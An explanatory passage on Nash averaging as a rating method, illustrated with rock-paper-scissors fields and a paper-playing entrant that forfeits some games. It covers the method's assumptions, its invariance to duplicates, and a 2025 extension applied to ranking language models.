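Here A(i, j) is how well i does against j, and p(j) is the equilibrium probability of picking j. In all three fields in the table, the mixture gives rock, paper and scissors a total weight of one third each, however many copies of each are entered, so every entrant has a rating of 0.

A new entrant always chooses paper but forfeits one game in five. In the field with 20 rock players, it averages about 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, which is better than scissors. Its Nash rating is 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, the lowest of all, because the extra rock players no longer raise its score.

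Nash averaging assumes that whoever picks the opponents picks them as well as possible from the entrants on the list. This is reasonable for someone preparing for a capable rival, but not for someone entering a tournament full of rock players, who needs to know that paper will win. Ratings can also change when a new kind of entrant joins the list. Without scissors, for example, the mixture would be all paper, and rock would have a rating of −1.

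The original method also covers only zero-sum comparisons between two players. In 2025, Luke Marris and colleagues extended it to any number of players and to games where interests partly agree, using coarse correlated equilibria instead. One application is ranking language models, where the test questions can include many near-copies of the same task. Adding an exact copy of a model or question doesn't change the ratings, but they still depend on which distinct models and questions are included.
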